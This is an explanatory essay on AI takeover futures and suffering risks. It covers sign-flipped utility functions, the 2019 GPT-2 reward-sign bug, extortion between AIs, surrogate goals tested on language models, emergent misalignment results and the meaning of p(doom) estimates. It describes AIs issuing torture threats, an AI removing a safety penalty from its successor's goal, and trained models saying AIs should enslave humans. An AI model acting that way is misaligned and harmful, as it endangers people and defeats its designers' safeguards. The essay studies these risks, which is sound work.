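In the first case, people build an AI that contains a perfect description V of what humans value, and they tell it to maximise V. An error then adds a minus sign, so the AI maximises −V and uses all its knowledge of what people love and fear to create the worst future it can. A cosmic ray could in theory flip the sign, though error-correcting memory would prevent that. Human slips are harder to rule out. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign replied that a hackers' email was "legitimate", and the hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", a two-letter slip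 that did more harm than a nonsensical reply would have.

In the second case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, and it gets the design slightly wrong. It creates trillions of people with severe depression or anxiety, and keeps making more because it believes, or its goal implies, that they are happy. Tomasik thinks this would involve far less suffering per mind than the flipped sign, since the AI wouldn't be trying to make anyone miserable. But this case is a little more realistic, because it requires only a flawed idea of happiness.

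An AI might also learn a real human value and give it too much weight. Sotala and Gloor mention that some doctors in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its values from such people might put propriety above preventing pain, and enforce that priority for ever.

Tomasik argues that as people do more work on alignment, the risk of a near miss, in which they give an AI a goal based on human values but get some details wrong, first rises and then falls. The risk is close to zero with no alignment work, because the AI ends up with a goal like paperclips that has nothing to do with people, and it is zero with perfect work, because the goal is exactly right.

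A toy model shows the shape. Let *a* stand for how much of the alignment problem people have solved, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the AI's goal concerns people at all with probability *a*, and that such a goal contains a serious mistake with probability 1 − *a*. Then

chance of a near miss = *a* × (1 − *a*)

| Share of the problem solved | Chance of a near miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
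| 0.8 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Going from 0.2 to 0.5 makes a near miss more likely, while going from 0.5 to 0.8 makes it less likely. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much people have already done. Tomasik gives no formula and doesn't say where the peak is, and most of the mistakes in this model need not cause suffering. Developers now train their models on human writing and human judgements with methods that often go wrong, so we are at least past the left-hand end of the curve.

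On Reducing Suffering, he also calculates whether teaching an AI that suffering is bad would help. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but one whose goal was accidentally reversed would produce the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, the lesson therefore increases expected suffering. He calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is bad on balance. Designers could also work on preventing the reversal.

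Tomasik does not claim that near misses are worse overall than paperclip maximisers. An AI with a flawed idea of happiness might still understand that being eaten alive is terrible and avoid creating it, but a paperclip maximiser simulating a billion years of evolution would have no reason to avoid it. The curve therefore shows only one kind of suffering risk, and alignment work could reduce the total risk of suffering even while making near misses more likely.

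### The day OpenAI flipped a sign

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training a version of the language model GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured whatever people would rate lowest. They had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after the training had finished.

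The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the incident as a low-stakes near miss. The model's text remained fluent but was bad in the way the raters had marked as worst, which was possible only because the model had learned something about their preferences.

But nothing terrible followed, because the researchers could correct the code and retrain the model. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the bug. A flipped sign would be catastrophic only in an AI that became too powerful to stop before anyone checked what it was doing.

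### Suffering as a threat

An AI could also cause suffering on purpose without valuing it, as a kidnapper hurts a hostage to get a ransom. Such a threat works only if its target cares about the hostage. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't give in to threats of human suffering, so an extorter would threaten to destroy its paperclips instead. An AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staples could fight a terrible war without either having a reason to torture anyone. This danger arises when at least one powerful agent cares about suffering, perhaps because people succeeded in aligning it.

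It might seem that clever agents would never carry out such threats, because torture gains them nothing once the other side has refused. But a threat that nobody would carry out is not believable, so an agent may bind itself in advance. Suppose it gains 10 units if the other side gives in and loses 2 by carrying out the threat if the other side refuses. If *p* is the chance that the other side gives in, then

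expected gain from making the threat = 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above one sixth, so the threat is worth making even if the other side refuses four times out of five, with each refusal leading to the harm.

Advanced AIs may be unusually good at binding themselves to future actions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's current plan for work on conflict between AIs, DiGiovanni notes that an AI could hand its decisions to another program whose instructions everybody can inspect. This could help AIs make honest deals, but it could also trap them in incompatible demands. Suppose two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before they discover that their demands add up to 120%. An AI could promise to back down if the other had already committed,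 but it might worry that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

DiGiovanni proposes making such failures less harmful rather than preventing every disagreement. The proposal uses safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one example, A demands half the influence over a new AI's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could agree that if their demands still clash, they will fight for control but not use the device. Neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. They could even simulate the fight and abide by the result.

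This arrangement seems attractive enough that AIs might adopt it without help, and DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but he worries about the exceptions. If failure becomes less harmful, an agent may demand more, just as a driver with good insurance may take more risks, so the other side may refuse the arrangement. Early developers could also rule it out by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, and then a war might kill all the humans who could give that approval.

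### Giving extortionists a harmless target

One such arrangement is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that other agents will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats from Bob. She changes her values so that she would also hate anyone making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob now demands money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but nobody dies if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat.

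The trick fails if Bob doesn't believe that Alice has changed, or if killing her is easier than making the sphere. It also fails if he can make a bigger threat by threatening both. Baumann therefore suggests a goal without an upper limit, such as preventing ever larger spheres, so that Bob can make bigger threats without mentioning murder. He argues that the change should make threats neither more nor less profitable for Bob, because a more profitable threat would attract extortionists and a less profitable one might lead them to punish people who use the trick. This is hard to arrange, since a new platinum mine could change the balance. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

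People have begun to test parts of this with language models. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens a model's user. In a typical threat, a rival says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business unless he leaves the local market. In the harmless version, she threatens to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

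They tried several methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. In a third, the model first checks whether a threat is the harmless kind. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, which leaves out the fact that nobody will get hurt. With that information, the model might be less likely to give in, and the rival would then go back to making real threats.

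Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did far better than simple prompting. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and simple prompting sometimes changed how models behaved in unrelated situations. These results suggest that developers can make a model react to a harmless threat much as it would to a real one. They are weaker evidence about a struggle between superintelligences, because the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, and a real extortionist would need proof that its target had adopted the goal.

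### Keeping far away from the worst outcomes

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* sets out a more general rule of Yudkowsky's. He calls an AI "hyperexistential" if its outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The rule is to keep an AI's design far enough from any hyperexistential design that no small change could turn one into the other.

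An AI that maximises a complete description V of human values breaks the rule, because a single minus sign separates it from an AI that maximises −V. It would also be easy to blackmail, since V identifies exactly what its owner would find most horrifying.

An obvious repair is to give the AI a harmless thing to hate even more. Let its goal be

U = V + W

where W is a large penalty for pieces of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on them. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with such paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Blackmailers would threaten to print the paper too. W works much like Alice's platinum sphere.

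Yudkowsky rejects this because the AI would want to get rid of W. Suppose the worst future for humans scores −100 on V, and a universe full of the paper scores −1,000 on W. The second has to be worse, or it wouldn't attract a flipped AI. Suppose also that the AI is designing its successor, and that there is one chance in a thousand that the successor's sign will flip. If the successor keeps W, a flip produces the paper, and if it doesn't, a flip produces the worst future for humans:

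expected loss if the successor keeps W = 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1

expected loss if the successor drops W = 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1

The AI can predict that nobody would ever print the paper if an AI's goal didn't mention it. It judges both options by its present goal, so it drops W. The successor then has only V as its goal, and a flipped sign is as dangerous as before.

Yudkowsky considers a second repair, in which W penalises something that people don't mind and that would happen at least once anyway. The AI would then have some reason to keep W, because deleting it would no longer guarantee that the event never happened. But the designers would have to choose the size of the penalty carefully. If it were too large, the AI would neglect everything else to prevent the event, and if it were too small, a flipped AI would go back to minimising V.

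Baumann thinks the original problem is solvable. The AI could also care about keeping its new goal unchanged, although a rule against ever changing goals might prevent useful changes. He also likes Armstrong's idea of choosing two different excellent futures and scoring the first as 1, the second as −1 and everything else as 0. An AI that maximises this score creates the first future, and one with a flipped sign creates the second. The idea depends on some assumptions about which mixtures of futures are possible, and it protects only against a flipped sign. If the designers describe one of the two futures badly, the AI could still create trillions of miserable people.

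Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a complete description of human values. Instead, it would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects that its operators had not approved. If people trained it on examples, they would label both a future in which everyone dies and one in which everyone suffers for ever as "bad". The AI would then avoid both without ranking one as worse, so flipping the sign of its goal or deleting part of it wouldn't point the AI towards torture.

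One drawback, which a reader of the page pointed out, is that an AI that can't tell death from something worse would have no reason to choose death over the worse outcome. Another reader doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, because to value something is to prefer it to something else. Language models strengthen this second objection because they have already been trained on countless descriptions of cruelty. Developers can still avoid building that information into a model's goal, but this is a much weaker form of separation than Yudkowsky had in mind.

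### Is extreme suffering too small a target?

Yudkowsky considers hyperexistential catastrophes unlikely even without special precautions. He argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us, since hardly any arrangements of atoms contain someone in agony, and that only an AI that specifically picks out terrible outcomes would create them. He thinks the danger still deserves attention because the outcomes are so bad, and because such a small set of outcomes should be easier to avoid than ordinary extinction.

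People who worry about suffering as a by-product reply that an AI could cause it without aiming at it, as slave traders did in pursuit of profit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, gives the example of trillions of artificial minds that might do computing work in terrible conditions because this happened to be efficient. If a maximiser's workers suffer, the universe full of paperclips that Yudkowsky uses as his standard of comparison is worse than an empty one.

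The two arguments partly concern different outcomes. Very few of the goals an AI might have would lead it to deliberately create as much agony as possible. Many more would lead it to devote a billionth of its resources to workers that sometimes suffer, though that future would contain far less suffering per unit of resources. Yudkowsky's argument is good evidence against the first outcome but has little bearing on the second.

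The chance of by-products depends on facts about minds, not on aim. Suppose an indifferent AI has taken over. Someone might accept the survey's 90% chance that digital minds are possible, and add a 20% chance that the cheapest workers or simulations would suffer and a 50% chance that the AI would run enough of them to matter:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9%

The last two numbers are only illustrations, and no experiment has measured either. A reader who thinks painless designs would work just as well could reasonably replace the 20% with 1%, which would bring the result below half a percent.

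The argument about small targets also assumes that an AI's goal could be almost anything. But an AI that learns from human writing learns about revenge and sadism, and training could push it towards a vengeful or sadistic character. This concern is behind much of the recent research by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure. In its review of 2025, it also described unpublished experiments on whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

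Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, shows that a model can become malicious surprisingly easily. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* summarises a study in *Nature* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), who trained models to write insecure computer code. Some of the models then said that AIs should enslave humans, and up to 50% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. In another experiment described on the same page, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training only on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

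A model that talks about slavery is very different from one that would pursue cruelty as a final goal for billions of years. The models trained on insecure code were also inconsistent and sometimes behaved well, and the short instruction that Jose and Stastny added during training prevented most of the effect in their model. But these results do weaken the claim that an AI is very unlikely to end up malicious. Even if malice is rare among all possible goals, it may be much more common among the characters that a language model has learned to imitate.

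One reason for optimism is that many people want happiness, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has argued that if pleasure and pain take equal amounts of energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure could lead to more pleasure than pain overall. This is reassuring if people keep some influence over the future, but not if an indifferent AI controls everything, because nobody would then be producing happiness on purpose.

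Preventing takeovers therefore removes some s-risks but not all. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that alignment research reliably reduces suffering, since an aligned AI would obey cruel owners as readily as kind ones, and partial success could cause a near miss. Gloor suggests also working on backup goals, which an AI would adopt if its main goal failed a safety check and which would be simple enough not to go badly wrong. Backup goals still need care, because if the goal were reducing suffering, other AIs could extort the AI by threatening to cause more of it.

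## How to tell the scenarios apart and rank them

An AI takeover could end in a universe of paperclips, a civilisation of contented machines or the torture of everyone alive. People often call all of these "doom", though hardly anyone thinks they are equally bad. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Who holds power?
- Are there human descendants?
- Does what exists have positive value?
- How much suffering does it contain?

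Value and suffering need separate answers because a future can contain a great deal of happiness and a great deal of agony at once.

| Future | Who holds power? | Human descendants? | Positive value? | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | One AI | No | No | None |
| Paperclips with a human reserve | One AI | Yes, on one planet | A little | As in ordinary life |
| Conscious successors | Many AIs | No, on the usual definition | A great deal | Some |
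| Busy unconscious economy | Automated firms | No | No, on most views | None |
| By-product suffering | One AI | No | No | Vast |
| Sign-flipped AI | One AI | Perhaps, as victims | No | As much as the AI can cause |
| Pleasant false utopia | An AI or a few people | Yes | Some, but much less than possible | Little |

Real futures could mix these types. For example, conscious successors might also keep a human reserve.

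The false utopia is the hardest scenario to recognise. An AI might give everybody a long and comfortable life but suppress any idea that could upset the arrangement, and people who grew up under it might never notice that anything was missing. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future can look like a utopia by common sense and still lose most of its possible value. For instance, a society might delight its human citizens but treat digital minds as badly as we treat farm animals.

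### Published classifications

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts catastrophes into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into anything greater. In a "shriek", it does develop, but achieves only a very narrow part of what would be possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things we value, or keeps hardly any of them.

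Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, such as an AI that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem and kills the person who asked the question. But a badly designed superintelligence can also cause a shriek. Moore (2016), summarising the scheme for Clearer Thinking, describes one that rules over miserable survivors for ever, and also lists a permanent dictatorship by a few people as a shriek. So the four kinds don't depend on who holds power. They don't depend on how much people suffer either, since a shriek could be a pleasant false utopia or a torture chamber.

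The definition of a bang also assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. Bostrom points this out, and says that if it were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as a disaster. In 2013 he replaced the four kinds with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Sotala and Gloor note that his chart of severities from that year has a level called "hellish" with no concrete outcomes in it.

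Sotala and Gloor fill that gap with their three grades of suffering risk. Their other category, value extinction, leaves open whether any humans survive, so it covers a paperclip maximiser whether or not it keeps some humans in a reserve. The category also depends on whether the AI's values are worthless to us, not on what the future contains. A paperclip maximiser that happened to employ a trillion happy workers would still meet the definition, although many people would think those workers' lives had value.

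In 2022 Soares graded futures by how much of their possible value they achieve. A "strong utopia", the best grade, achieves at least 95% of it, and a "strong dystopia" is about as bad as physically possible. If people filled the reachable universe with lives as good as that of a fairly happy person in 2022, he would call the result only "pretty good". Two lower grades, both called "meh", are no worse than an empty universe, but one has plenty of conscious experience and the other has little or none. He thought a misaligned superintelligence had about a 90% chance of leaving a universe that mostly lacked consciousness.

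This scale leaves out human descendants. A million happy people on one planet would hardly affect the total, so the paperclip future gets the same grade with or without them. Soares considers power separately, by asking how the future would go under different rulers. He doesn't assume that humans would do well just because they stayed in charge. He guesses that if they somehow never built superintelligence, there would be an 80% chance that aliens or an alien-built AI would eventually take their part of the universe. The grades also depend on the grader's values. A reader who asked whose idea of value to use was told to use their own, so two people could grade the same future differently while agreeing on the facts.

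Pressman describes doom as an onion with seven layers:

1. People feel useless because machines do everything better, including being good company.
2. People never get the future without death or scarcity that some of them had hoped for.
3. War and falling birth rates shrink humanity while machines replace soldiers and workers.
4. A successor species wipes us out.
5. A paperclip maximiser does.
6. Somebody finds a "recipe for ruin", an invention that can destroy civilisation.
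7. An AI tortures us.

The third layer is less final than it sounds. Pressman compares it to the decline in American horses from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023. If the US human population fell by the same share, it would return to roughly its 1906 level.

His list distinguishes worthwhile successors from paperclips, and death from torture. It leaves out who holds power, since anything in the first three layers could happen under human governments or AIs. It also mixes outcomes with causes. A recipe for ruin is a cause whose outcome can vary, since an engineered plague might kill everyone or leave enough people to rebuild.

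### How moral views rank them

People with different moral views rank these futures differently. The numbers below are invented to allow a comparison. They are based on the assumptions that anyone an AI kills dies painlessly and that, in the unconscious economy, the present generation lives comfortably but has no children. The last two rows aren't takeovers and are included for a later comparison.

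| Future | Present people who live well (billions, out of 8) | Later happy lives (trillions) | Later miserable lives (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclips with a human reserve | 1 | 1.01, all human | 0.01 |
| Conscious successors | 0 | 710, all artificial | 10 |
| Busy unconscious economy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| By-product suffering | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Sign-flipped AI | 0 (it torments all 8) | 0 | 1,000 |
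| Pleasant false utopia | 8 | 301, all human | 1 |
| Good human future | 8 | 1,010, all human | 10 |
| Ruined civilisation | 0.4 | 0.6, all human | 0.1 |

Someone who sums happiness and suffering can use Sotala and Gloor's scoring, which counts each happy life as +1 and each miserable one as −1. Someone who cares only about people alive now gives +1 to each of the 8 billion who lives well, 0 to each who dies and −1 to each whom the AI torments. Someone who strictly puts suffering first counts only miserable lives and prefers as few as possible. Someone who values humanity's continuation counts later human lives that go well.

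| Future | Sum (trillions) | Present people (billions) | Suffering first (trillions) | Human continuation (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious successors | 700 (1st) | 0 (joint 4th) | 10 (5th) | 0 (joint 3rd) |
| Pleasant false utopia | 300 (2nd) | 8 (joint 1st) | 1 (4th) | 301 (1st) |
| Paperclips with a human reserve | 1 (3rd) | 1 (3rd) | 0.01 (3rd) | 1.01 (2nd) |
| Busy unconscious economy | 0.008 (4th) | 8 (joint 1st) | 0 (joint 1st) | 0 (joint 3rd) |
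| Paperclips | 0 (5th) | 0 (joint 4th) | 0 (joint 1st) | 0 (joint 3rd) |
| By-product suffering | −50 (6th) | 0 (joint 4th) | 50 (6th) | 0 (joint 3rd) |
| Sign-flipped AI | −1,000 (7th) | −8 (7th) | 1,000 (7th) | Below 0, if any victims are human (7th) |

The successors' rank depends the most on what we value. They rank first if we add up everybody's welfare, no better than paperclips if we care only about people alive now, and below paperclips if we prioritise preventing suffering.

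Few people hold the strict version of that last view, on which one miserable life outweighs any number of happy ones. Sotala and Gloor describe several milder ideas that point in the same direction, such as giving extra weight to whoever is worst off. Suppose one miserable life counts as much as *w* happy ones. A future is then worse than an empty universe if

*w* > happy lives ÷ miserable lives

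The threshold is 710 ÷ 10 = 71 for the successors, 101 for the human reserve and 301 for the false utopia. Someone who thinks a miserable life is ten times as bad as a happy one is good would prefer the successors to the paperclips, but someone who puts the figure at a hundred would prefer the paperclips.

The view that counts only present people has a different problem, because it has to treat creating a new person as neutral. Imagine an AI can create Anna with a good life, create her with an excellent life, or not create her at all. If both lives are exactly as good as her never existing, they must be as good as each other, but the excellent life is clearly better for Anna. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves as saying that it is remarkably difficult to state this kind of neutrality acceptably.

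Many people who find the view attractive also think it is bad to create someone who will be miserable, even though it isn't good to create someone who will be happy. If we add this belief, the false utopia gains 8 billion from present people but loses 1,000 billion for its later miserable lives, while the human reserve gains 1 billion and loses 10 billion. Both then rank below paperclips, and the order is almost the same as when suffering takes priority.

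For someone who values humanity's continuation, the ranking depends mostly on what counts as human. If we think of artificial minds as our heirs, as Hanson does, the successors' 710 trillion happy lives move them from joint third place to first. Pressman would accept something as his descendant only if it considered him its ancestor, which excludes a machine that merely replaced us.

The sign-flipped AI ranks last under all four views, and by-product suffering never ranks above plain paperclips. Sotala and Gloor therefore suggest that people with different values look for work that reduces the risk of either extinction or vast suffering without increasing the other risk.

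### Two buttons

Pressman presents the choice as two buttons. The first pauses AI development for 30 years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war. That war would kill about 95% of people and leave the survivors without industry until humanity died out tens of thousands of years later. The second continues development, with a 10% chance of the murderous successors whose future is worth 70% as much as ours.

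The successors in the tables are worth 700 and a good human future 1,000, which matches his 70%. If each button leads to a good human future whenever the disaster doesn't happen, the expected results are:

| What counts | Pause | Carry on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy minus miserable lives (trillions) | 850 | 970 | Carry on |
| Present people who live well (billions) | 6.86 | 7.2 | Carry on |
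| Miserable lives (trillions) | 8.5 | 10 | Pause |
| Later happy human lives (trillions) | 859 | 909 | Carry on |

Someone who puts suffering first would rank the pause higher, but only because a ruined civilisation never fills the galaxies with people, some of whom would be miserable. Someone who simply wanted some humans to survive the century would also choose the pause, since the war leaves about 400 million people alive and the successors leave no humans.

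At these odds, carrying on has the higher sum even if paperclips take over, but the value of the successors matters more if takeover is likelier. With a probability *p* of takeover, carrying on is worth

1,000 × (1 − *p*) + (value of what takes over) × *p*

This stays above the pause's 850 only while *p* is below about 15% if paperclips take over, or below about 50% if the successors do. Confidence in good successors could therefore more than triple the risk of takeover that someone would accept. That confidence makes no difference to someone who counts only people alive now, since they all die either way.

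The buttons also leave out important possibilities. Carrying on has no risk of nuclear war in this example, although a race to build AI might make war more likely. If the war had the same 15% chance either way, carrying on would only add the danger of a takeover. And people who paused for 30 years might still face that danger afterwards. Pressman asks readers to accept the options first and argue about the premises separately. That is fair in a thought experiment, but if anyone uses it to decide whether to pause, the answer depends mostly on the premises.

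### What a "p(doom)" measures

Many people sum up their view of AI risk in a single number called "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that many people don't give a time frame.

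The list gives 46% for Christiano, for example, but any of three estimates he made in 2023 could count as his p(doom). The 46% was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He also gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans would die within those ten years.

Recent estimates also concern different outcomes. A March 2026 paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The original asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Before the event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to the adapted question was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to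 who chooses to attend such an event, and partly to differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on these risks, asked attendees how likely they thought "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared a set of ideas.

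In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10–25% chance of a broader set of outcomes, in which events go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

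| Future | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI kills everyone within ten years | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Yes | Yes, if soon enough | Yes |
| Paperclips with a human reserve | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conscious successors | Usually | Yes, if soon enough | Depends on how one values them |
| Busy unconscious economy | Yes | No | Probably |
| By-product suffering | Yes | Yes, if soon enough | Yes |
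| Sign-flipped AI | Yes | Not if it keeps its victims alive | Yes |
| Pleasant false utopia | Only if people have lost control | No | Probably not |

Hubinger's event is the most clearly defined, but it excludes the worst future in the table if the AI prefers to keep people alive. The wording about disempowerment covers nearly everything, including some futures without an AI takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship by a few people who control the AIs. At the summit, 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more work on that danger.

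They also disagreed about what the question meant. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if present-day humans were gone. Another excluded deliberately handing power to a successor species that kept many of our values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely, and added that such a future might not be bad.

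The same number can therefore stand for very different beliefs. Suppose two people both give a 20% chance of extinction or disempowerment and otherwise expect a good human future. One thinks the whole 20% consists of conscious successors. The other divides it into 18% paperclips and 2% sign-flipped AI. When we sum happiness and suffering, their expected futures are worth

0.80 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 700 = 940

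0.80 × 1,000 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = 780

For someone who counts only people alive now, the two are nearly equal, at 6.4 and 6.24 billion good lives.

One person can also give different answers to different questions without changing their view. Someone who expects a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, and a further 20% chance that it confines humanity to a reserve, could truthfully answer 5% to a question about extinction and 25% to the summit's question. If the two answers were reported separately, they would seem to come from people who disagree about the risk.

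Some of the variation is noise. In the 2022 round of the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered the two questions, and many had probably not thought about either for long.

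People's probability estimates also don't measure how much they worry about the outcome. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which researchers described their concerns in their own words. Extinction wasn't their main worry, and most of their concerns were more immediate. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since someone can think a disaster is that likely and still worry more about problems that already exist.

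Pressman used to give 12% in private but stopped offering a number in public, because people drew conclusions from it that he didn't accept. He imagines someone in 1900 who puts the chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect at 20%. A questioner demands that this person support a ban on all industrial machinery, and calls them reckless when they refuse. Even if 20% is a good estimate, the questioner can't tell from it which disaster the person has in mind, how bad they think it would be, or whether a ban would make it less likely.
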